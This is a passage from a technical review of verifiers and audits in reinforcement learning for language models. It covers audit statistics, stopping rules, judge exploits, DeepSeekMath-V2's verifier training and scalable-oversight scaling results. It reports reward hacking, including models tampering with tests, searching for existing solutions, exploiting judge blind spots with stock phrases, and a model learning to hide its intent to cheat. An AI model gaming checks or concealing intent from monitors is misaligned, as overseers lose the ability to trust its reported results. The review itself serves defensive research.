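All of these methods assume the trusted check is correct. On the MATH problems, Kiyani and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare answers with a reference, so their measured error rates don't account for any mistakes GPT-4o made. Moya and colleagues' correction assumes exact labels, and Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier. None of these experiments therefore shows what happens when the trusted check consistently misses certain kinds of errors.

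Random mistakes mainly distort the measurement. Let h be the true share of accepted attempts that are wrong. If the trusted check misses a fraction f of these errors and wrongly fails a fraction m of the correct attempts, the audit will report

measured share = h × (1 − f) + (1 − h) × m

With h = 2%, f = 20% and m = 3%, the audit reports an error rate of 4.5%, and about two thirds of the attempts it reports as errors are correct. Checking every reported error a second time removes most of these false alarms. This is a good use of expert time when accepted errors are rare, because there are few reports to review.

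In training, random mistakes in the audits weaken the correction. With the simple fine described above and λ = 1, the average reward for an accepted attempt is 1 − m if it is correct and f if it is wrong. The difference, 1 − m − f, is positive for any reasonable check, so the policy should still learn in the right direction.

A systematic blind spot is more dangerous. If the trusted check always misses one kind of accepted error, that kind keeps its full reward of 1, while the fines reduce the average reward for other accepted errors to zero. Training could then replace detectable errors with ones the audit misses, and the audit results would steadily improve. The argument about the three possible worlds applies here too, because the record is the same whether the attempts that passed both checks are right or wrong.

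The developer can estimate how often the trusted check misses errors by mixing known wrong attempts into the audit queue without telling the auditors. These should include attempts that the verifier has wrongly accepted before. The trusted check is also more useful if it works differently from the verifier. A second language model may miss the same errors as the first, while running a program or having an expert read the solution is more likely to catch them.

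Some audits should never affect the reward. Once audit results influence training, the policy is under pressure to pass the audits as well as to satisfy the verifier. Similarly, a model that OpenAI penalized for revealing its intention to cheat learned to hide that intention. A separate set of audits, preferably done by other people or with another method, can show whether the corrected policy is really improving. The trusted check should also run where the policy can't read or change it.

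### A monitoring routine

The following routine applies these ideas to a training run:

1. **Log every attempt.** Keep its problem, verdict, score, length and any crash in the verifier, along with the verifier's version. Save checkpoints of the policy often enough to return to an earlier one.
2. **Watch for changes that might signal an exploit.** These include a sudden rise in reward, a new phrase that spreads through accepted attempts, much shorter responses, and more groups in which every attempt passes. None of these proves that anything is wrong, but each shows where to look.
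3. **Draw the audit sample at random.** Give every accepted attempt a known chance of selection greater than zero, and take no more than one attempt per problem where possible. Hide the verifier's score from the auditors.
4. **Audit a smaller sample of rejected attempts.** This shows whether the verifier has started to reject more correct work.
5. **Compare the reward with audited correctness at each checkpoint**, and decide whether to continue, pause or stop.

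The developer can audit suspicious attempts more heavily without distorting the estimated error rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accepted attempts look suspicious. The developer audits 50 of them and finds 20 errors, then audits 45 of the other 900 and finds one. Each error found in the first group represents two errors in that group, and the one found in the second group represents 20. The estimated total is 60 errors, or 6% of accepted attempts. Dividing 21 errors by 95 audits would give 22%.

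Audits should be frequent early in the run. In Egashira and colleagues' near-miss experiment, the verifier's false positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps, so a first audit at step 100 would have come too late.

If accepted attempts get a reward of 1 and rejected ones get 0, the average reward is simply the acceptance rate. Multiplying it by the share of audited accepted attempts that are correct gives the share of all attempts that are both correct and accepted. The difference between this and the reward is the gap to watch. A run might look like this, with 200 accepted attempts audited each time:

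| Audit | Average reward | Accepted attempts that are correct | Attempts both correct and accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22% | 82% | 18% | 4 points |
| Second | 40% | 75% | 30% | 10 points |
| Third | 60% | 45% | 27% | 33 points |

At the second audit, the gap has grown but the policy is much better than before, so training can continue while someone examines the errors. By the third, the gap has grown by another 23 points and correctness seems to have fallen by 3 points. The standard error of the change in correctness is about 2.4 points, so the fall could be chance. With 800 audits at each of these two checkpoints, the standard error would be 1.2 points and the same fall would be fairly convincing.

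A reasonable rule is to pause the run and audit more attempts when the gap has grown since the previous audit by more than two standard errors and by more than a margin fixed in advance, such as 10 points. If correctness has fallen by more than two standard errors from its best value while the reward has risen, the run should stop. The developer can check the sample of rejected attempts to see whether the verifier is now rejecting the missing correct work. If it is, the verifier still needs attention, but the policy may be fine.

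The 10-point margin is a judgement, because none of these studies tested a stopping rule. A large but stable gap isn't a sufficient reason to stop. For example, Zhang's weak tests produced a gap of about 8 points with almost no loss of accuracy on new tasks. With many audits, a difference of two standard errors will sometimes occur by chance, so the developer should confirm the fall on a fresh sample before abandoning the run.

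After stopping, the developer should return to the last checkpoint at which audited correctness was still rising, find out what the accepted errors have in common, and repair the verifier before training again. Continuing from the latest checkpoint may not work even with a perfect verifier, because a collapsed policy produces very few correct answers to reward.

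## Improving the verifier as the policy improves

Repairing a verifier fixes the errors that the last policy exposed. The next policy will make different mistakes, and a verifier that catches most of a weak model's errors can miss most of a stronger model's. A developer who keeps training the policy therefore also needs a source of better verdicts.

### Why verification is worth more with a larger budget

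A developer could avoid verifiers by training the policy to imitate correct solutions from an expert, such as a stronger model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman et al., 2025) compares imitation with training on a verifier's verdicts on the policy's own attempts. It proves that, under certain conditions, verification makes better use of a growing token budget.

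In their setting, the policy can write up to H tokens per problem, and its reward is the number of tokens left when it reaches a correct solution. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, a policy that succeeds after 4,000 earns 6,000. Imitation learns from n correct expert solutions, while verification learns from n of the policy's own attempts and a reward label for each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the trained policies fall short of the expert by

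imitation: at least H / √n in the worst case

verification: at most H / n

If the training set grows in step with the budget (n = H), imitation falls short by √H and verification by a constant, so the gap between them grows as √H.

The proof needs two conditions on the starting policy. The policy's attempts at a problem must vary widely in reward, for example because some take far longer than others. Imitation then needs many examples because it has to copy solutions of many lengths and styles, including slow ones. The policy must also have a reasonable chance of doing slightly better than its average, because verification works by reinforcing the above-average attempts. The theorem does not assume that checking is easier than solving.

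When H and n grow together, the gap grows in tokens but shrinks as a share of the maximum reward, which is H tokens. When both are 10,000, √H is 100, or 1% of the maximum. When both are a million, it is 1,000, or 0.1%. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the gap in accuracy keeps widening. If the training set stays the same size while the budget grows, imitation's shortfall remains a fixed share of the maximum.

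Experiments on mathematics problems fit the theory. With Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, imitation did worse when the starting model's solutions were more varied, and its disadvantage grew with test-time compute. Setlur and colleagues also found that a simple best-of-N search beat S1, a model trained by imitation, across a range of compute budgets.

The theorem assumes that someone can label the attempts correctly. It is a good argument for having a verifier, but it doesn't establish how good the verifier has to be.

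### What a weak verifier costs the policy

Plesner and colleagues tested this directly by changing the verifier and keeping the policy the same. In the experiments described earlier, they rewarded Qwen3 8B by running tests on its Python programs. Here, a language model instead read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The scores are the best that each policy reached when the team ran the real tests:

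| Verifier | Best score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.487 | – |
| 4-billion-parameter model | 0.704 | 53% |
| 30-billion-parameter model | 0.871 | 93% |
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 100% |

With the smaller verifier, the policy missed almost half of its possible improvement, and its best score was 20 points lower. In the team's experiments with random errors, flipping the verdicts of 40% of groups lowered the best score by only 8 points. But there was only one training run with each model verifier, and the two verifiers differed in both how often they erred and the kinds of errors they made. Plesner and colleagues say they can't tell which difference mattered.

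Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, compared more verifiers. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions with reference answers, and one correct and one wrong response to each. At least two people checked every response. Because exactly half the responses are correct, J is twice the accuracy minus 1. A harder set contains 1,000 responses on which five strong language models had split three to two. These are the results for the five verifiers that the team then used in training:

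| Verifier | Accuracy | J | Accuracy on the harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.22 | 33.9% |
| Math-Verify (rule-based) | 67.0% | 0.34 | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | 72.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | 84.3% |

About 71% of the responses in the harder set are wrong, so a program that rejected every response would score nearly as well there as Qwen3-4B. The set is somewhat unfair to language models, since Yan and colleagues chose responses that language models had disagreed on.

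The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, using each verifier in turn. The two most accurate, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, produced significant gains on three mathematics benchmarks. Yan and colleagues warn that weaker verifiers may make the policy worse. Random errors could not explain such a decline, because J is positive for every verifier in the table. The policy may have learned to exploit verifier errors, or the verifiers may have been less accurate on its attempts than on the benchmark.

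A smaller verifier can match or beat a larger one. The specialized verifier xVerify-0.5B scored 82.5% on the main set, about the same as Llama-3.3-70B, a general model 140 times its size. Without reference answers, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, below that of Qwen3-1.7B with them. A developer whose verifier is falling behind may therefore improve it more with better answer keys or specialized training than with a bigger model.

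Using a larger judge also gives little protection against exploits. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. A policy trained against a judge with this weakness ended up writing "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. Measuring the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers would not have revealed the problem, as with the fine-tuned judge that accepted an opening brace.

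### Training a proof verifier and its policy together

The policies discussed so far had fixed verifiers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek-AI system in which the policy and the verifier improve in turn. The system writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, so it can't rely on an answer key or Lean to check them.

The team began with the verifier. They collected 17,503 problems that ask for a proof, had a model attempt them, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and then give a score. If it gave the right format, its reward was

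1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Under this reward, the verifier can still earn full marks if it gives a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms and used these grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems the verifier lists exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of the verifier's criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, without changing the accuracy of its scores. But the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so part of the gain may reflect the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier grades highly, rather than better ones.

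Next, the team trained the policy with the verifier's scores as rewards. They noticed that when the policy had to write a proof and judge it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they rewarded the self-assessment too:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The proof score comes from the verifier. The assessment score is high if the policy's own score is close to the verifier's and the meta-verifier finds the policy's reasons sound. If the reasons get full marks, the rewards are:

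| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that has written a bad proof gets a higher reward if it reports the failure, and a higher one still if it fixes the proof before finishing. The extra term should also help on very hard problems. If every proof in a group scores 0, GRPO normally provides no learning signal, but here it can still favour the attempts in which the policy reported that its proof was wrong.

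However, these incentives reward agreement with the verifier, which can differ from honesty. If the verifier wrongly scores a flawed proof 1, a policy that identified the flaw and scored itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that claimed success earns 1. Training therefore favors learning the verifier's blind spots as well as its standards.

### Using more checks to label harder proofs

As the policy improved, it wrote proofs whose flaws the verifier often missed on a single reading. Those proofs were the most useful ones for further training, but experts needed more and more time to label them. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with repeated checks:

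1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times, independently.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier judges several times whether the problem is real. The majority decides.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no check finds a real problem, the proof gets a 1. The team discards any remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

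Suppose the verifier detects a particular flaw only 20% of the time. With 16 independent analyses, the chance that at least one detects it is 97%. Training on the resulting label can then teach the verifier to find such flaws in one reading, so running many checks during training can improve each later check.

The meta-verifier matters because repeated checks also multiply false alarms. If the verifier reports a flaw in a sound proof 5% of the time, at least one of 16 analyses will report a flaw in 56% of sound proofs. If the meta-verifier filters out nine in ten of these false reports, only about 8% of sound proofs will still have one. Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, so the meta-verifier can plausibly be this reliable even when the verifier isn't.

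This procedure replaced all human labels in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks. But it can only improve detection of flaws that the verifier already detects sometimes. If all 16 analyses miss a certain kind of flaw, the proof gets a label of 1, and training on that label makes the next verifier accept the flaw more confidently. Occasional labels from experts are still the safest way to check for this.

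### Which results people confirmed

The finished model solves hard problems by searching. It writes 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, for a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its analyses, writes a revised proof for each pair, and repeats the process for up to 16 rounds. It stops early if a proof passes all 64 of its analyses.

Experts graded some of the reported results, but the model's own verifier graded others:

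| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, an undergraduate competition | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's DeepThink on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Experts |
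| 91 Chinese league-level problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Own verifier |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad | Scores rose with more rounds of revision | Own verifier |

The expert-graded results are strong evidence that a learned verifier can guide a policy to correct proofs. The highest human score on that Putnam was 90. The last two rows are much weaker evidence, because training had optimized this model, but not its competitors, to score well with that verifier.

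Shao and colleagues report that the proofs for the fully solved competition problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs. This is encouraging, but only four of the 24 competition problems were not fully solved, which is far too few to estimate how often a flawed proof would pass all 64 checks.

### When the policy's own answers set the reward

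DeepSeekMath-V2 began with labels from mathematicians. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, studies what happens when the reward comes only from the policy. One common method samples a group of attempts at a problem and rewards those that give the most frequent answer. Others reward the policy for being confident.

Majority voting is a perfect verifier on the problems the policy already tends to get right, but a harmful one on many of the rest. When the correct answer wins, the vote accepts every correct attempt and nothing else, so J is 1. Now suppose 16 attempts contain seven copies of one wrong answer, five correct answers and four other wrong answers. The vote accepts the seven copies and rejects everything else, so its TPR is 0, its FPR is 7/11 and its J is −0.64.

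He and colleagues show how this strengthens whatever the policy already favours. With the usual penalty of strength β for drifting, the best possible response to one vote is

new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% probability would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A real training step produces only part of this increase, but if the same answer keeps winning, its probability approaches 100% whether or not it is correct.

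The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with this reward. At first, the model matched or beat a copy trained on true answers. Later, its reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning delayed the collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Rewards based on the model's confidence failed in other ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

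Over 600 steps, the policy stayed stable when trained on 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems where the majority answer was almost always wrong still improved its results on two competitions. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the policy only locally, and they measured less drift from the starting model. Since the labels for those 32 problems were nearly all wrong, the gains must have come mostly from abilities the model already had, as in the experiments with random rewards.

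This makes self-generated rewards useful for briefly adapting a model to a particular set of problems, but poorly suited to long training. The time until collapse may also help a developer choose a model. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from training on true answers, and testing for collapse used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. The test requires true answers, because He and colleagues define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%, although they say it needs no answer key.

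They got better results by having the policy check its own work on Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier, where checking is easy. A separate prompt asked the same model whether each result was right. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the policy began to exploit its own judgement, but their accuracy then recovered, and the policy's true accuracy kept rising. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base model learned with only one of two versions of the checking prompt, so the method can fail even on simple arithmetic if the model doesn't follow the checking instructions.

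Adding a few trusted checks might prevent the collapse that majority voting causes. In the arithmetic experiments with planted errors, using a perfect verifier on every tenth step kept accuracy improving in the milder cases. Errors from majority voting have a different source, so a developer would need to test whether so few checks are enough to prevent the collapse.

### Whether any verifier can stay fixed

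He and colleagues argue that external checks don't have this problem, because a compiler or a proof checker remains equally reliable however capable the policy becomes. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the developers of the Qwen models argue instead that no fixed reward can remain effective as the policy improves. They say every check is a proxy for what people want, and a stronger policy gets better at finding where the two differ.

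How often a verifier needs revision as the policy improves depends on how much of the task it checks. A proof checker remains just as reliable on a formal statement, so the developer can leave it alone if the statement captures the problem exactly. But tests for a software task cover only part of what the user asked for. The policy finds more ways to pass the same tests without doing the task, so their false positive rate rises.

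In its programming experiments, for example, the Qwen team removed later changes from each project's history and cut off internet access where the task didn't need it, then reviewed how an internal model had worked on its tasks. The model passed the tests 60% of the time overall, but 72% of the time when it had searched for an existing solution, which it did in about 4% of attempts. Attempts in which it tampered with the tests succeeded less often, 47% of the time. These figures are only correlations, but they suggest that the earlier defences had blocked some shortcuts and missed others.

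The team then added a judge to filter out unclear or badly tested tasks and a monitor to watch for illegitimate behaviour. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of issues resolved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share resolved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If both are shares of all issues, the apparent success rate fell from 69% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at the test results would have concluded that the policy had got worse when it had become much better.

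The filter matters more as the policy improves. The Qwen team found that faulty tasks were much more common among those their model never solved. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks have tests that no correct solution can pass. When the policy solves half of the sound tasks, about 10% of the unsolved ones are faulty, and this rises to about half when it solves 95% of the sound tasks. At that point, a developer who trains mainly on unsolved tasks is using much of the compute on tasks the policy can't learn from.

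### Revising a judge in rounds

In *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a policy gains from a revised judge. Their system, VeriFine, trains models that explain and choose actions for self-driving cars and robots. A judge scores the explanations against a list of criteria. When progress stalls, or when the judge's reward stops tracking a separate measure of quality, experts review cases where the judge seems unsure or inconsistent. The system revises the criteria until the judge's scores fit the experts' scores, then shows the experts any remaining disagreements, and they sometimes change their own scores.

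In the driving experiment, every policy started from the same model and had the same training budget. Another judge, which compares explanations with human-written ones, gave the reasoning scores:

| Judge used in training | Reasoning score | Average error in the predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 60.6 | 2.14 m |
| First version | 67.3 | 2.18 m |
| Third version | 71.6 | 2.12 m |

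Two revisions added 4.3 points with no increase in the policy's training budget, and they reversed a slight decline in driving accuracy. The judge also chose the training examples, so some of the gain may have come from better examples rather than better rewards. The changes in driving accuracy are too small to be strong evidence.

VeriFine collects new cases for its judge from the latest policy. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to do this in *Verify to Amplify*. In their model, a policy writes a solution one step at a time and must try again whenever the verifier rejects a step, so the verdicts affect what the policy writes next. If the verifier wrongly rejects a good step, the policy may turn to a kind of solution that rarely appeared in the verifier's training data. Balcan and colleagues prove that a verifier trained on a fixed record of the policy's work with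 an expert can accept far more wrong steps than one trained with labels on the solutions that result from its own verdicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a practical case in which a process verifier trained in advance became less accurate as reinforcement learning went on.

The theory also shows that, as in best-of-N selection, wrong acceptances matter more than wrong rejections, which mostly cost extra attempts. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the policy gets each one right 20% of the time, and it keeps trying until the verifier accepts a step. Without a verifier, it would get all ten right about once in 10 million tries. With one, the chances are:

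| Verifier's TPR on steps | Verifier's FPR on steps | All ten accepted steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 13% |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 80% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 100% |

The verifier in the last row rejects half of all correct steps, but the policy needs only about ten tries per step. However, allowing no wrong acceptances can lead to many wrong rejections. Balcan and colleagues give examples in which allowing the verifier one more wrong acceptance while it learns prevents an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections.

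Their results assume that an expert can point to the first wrong step, or that the developer has a few correct solutions to each problem. They also assume that the policy responds to the verifier but isn't trained, so they don't cover the case where the policy and verifier both keep improving.

### How far the verifier can fall behind

These experiments don't establish a general rule for how much better the verifier has to become as the policy gets larger, because none of them trains policies of several sizes against verifiers of several sizes.

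*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Each player has a general capability rating and a separate rating for each game. Both use the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the points. The game rating rises linearly with general capability between a lower plateau, where the player isn't capable enough to play the game properly, and an upper plateau, where extra capability no longer helps.

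Engels and colleagues use these curves to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. With a gap of 400 points in general capability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger.

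Closing a gap in several small steps makes each step safer, but every step has to succeed. Suppose game ratings rise point for point with general capability and the outcomes of the steps are independent. The chance of overseeing a system 400 points stronger then depends on whether the game favours the overseer:

| Steps | No advantage for the overseer | Advantage worth 600 points |
|---|---|---|
| One of 400 points | 9% | 76% |
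| Two of 200 points | 6% | 83% |
| Four of 100 points | 2% | 80% |

Small steps help only if the overseer already has a large advantage, and even then, too many steps lower the chance of success. When checking a task is no easier than cheating on it, a chain of overseers does worse than a single overseer.

These games are an incomplete guide to RLVR because their success rates depend only on how capable the two players are. In training, the policy is scored by the same verifier millions of times and learns from every verdict, so a trick that works once in 100 attempts at the start may work almost every time by the end. The verifier may also have an answer key, permission to run code, or enough compute to read each proof 64 times. In *VerifyBench*, a reference answer more than made up for a nearly 19-fold difference in model size.
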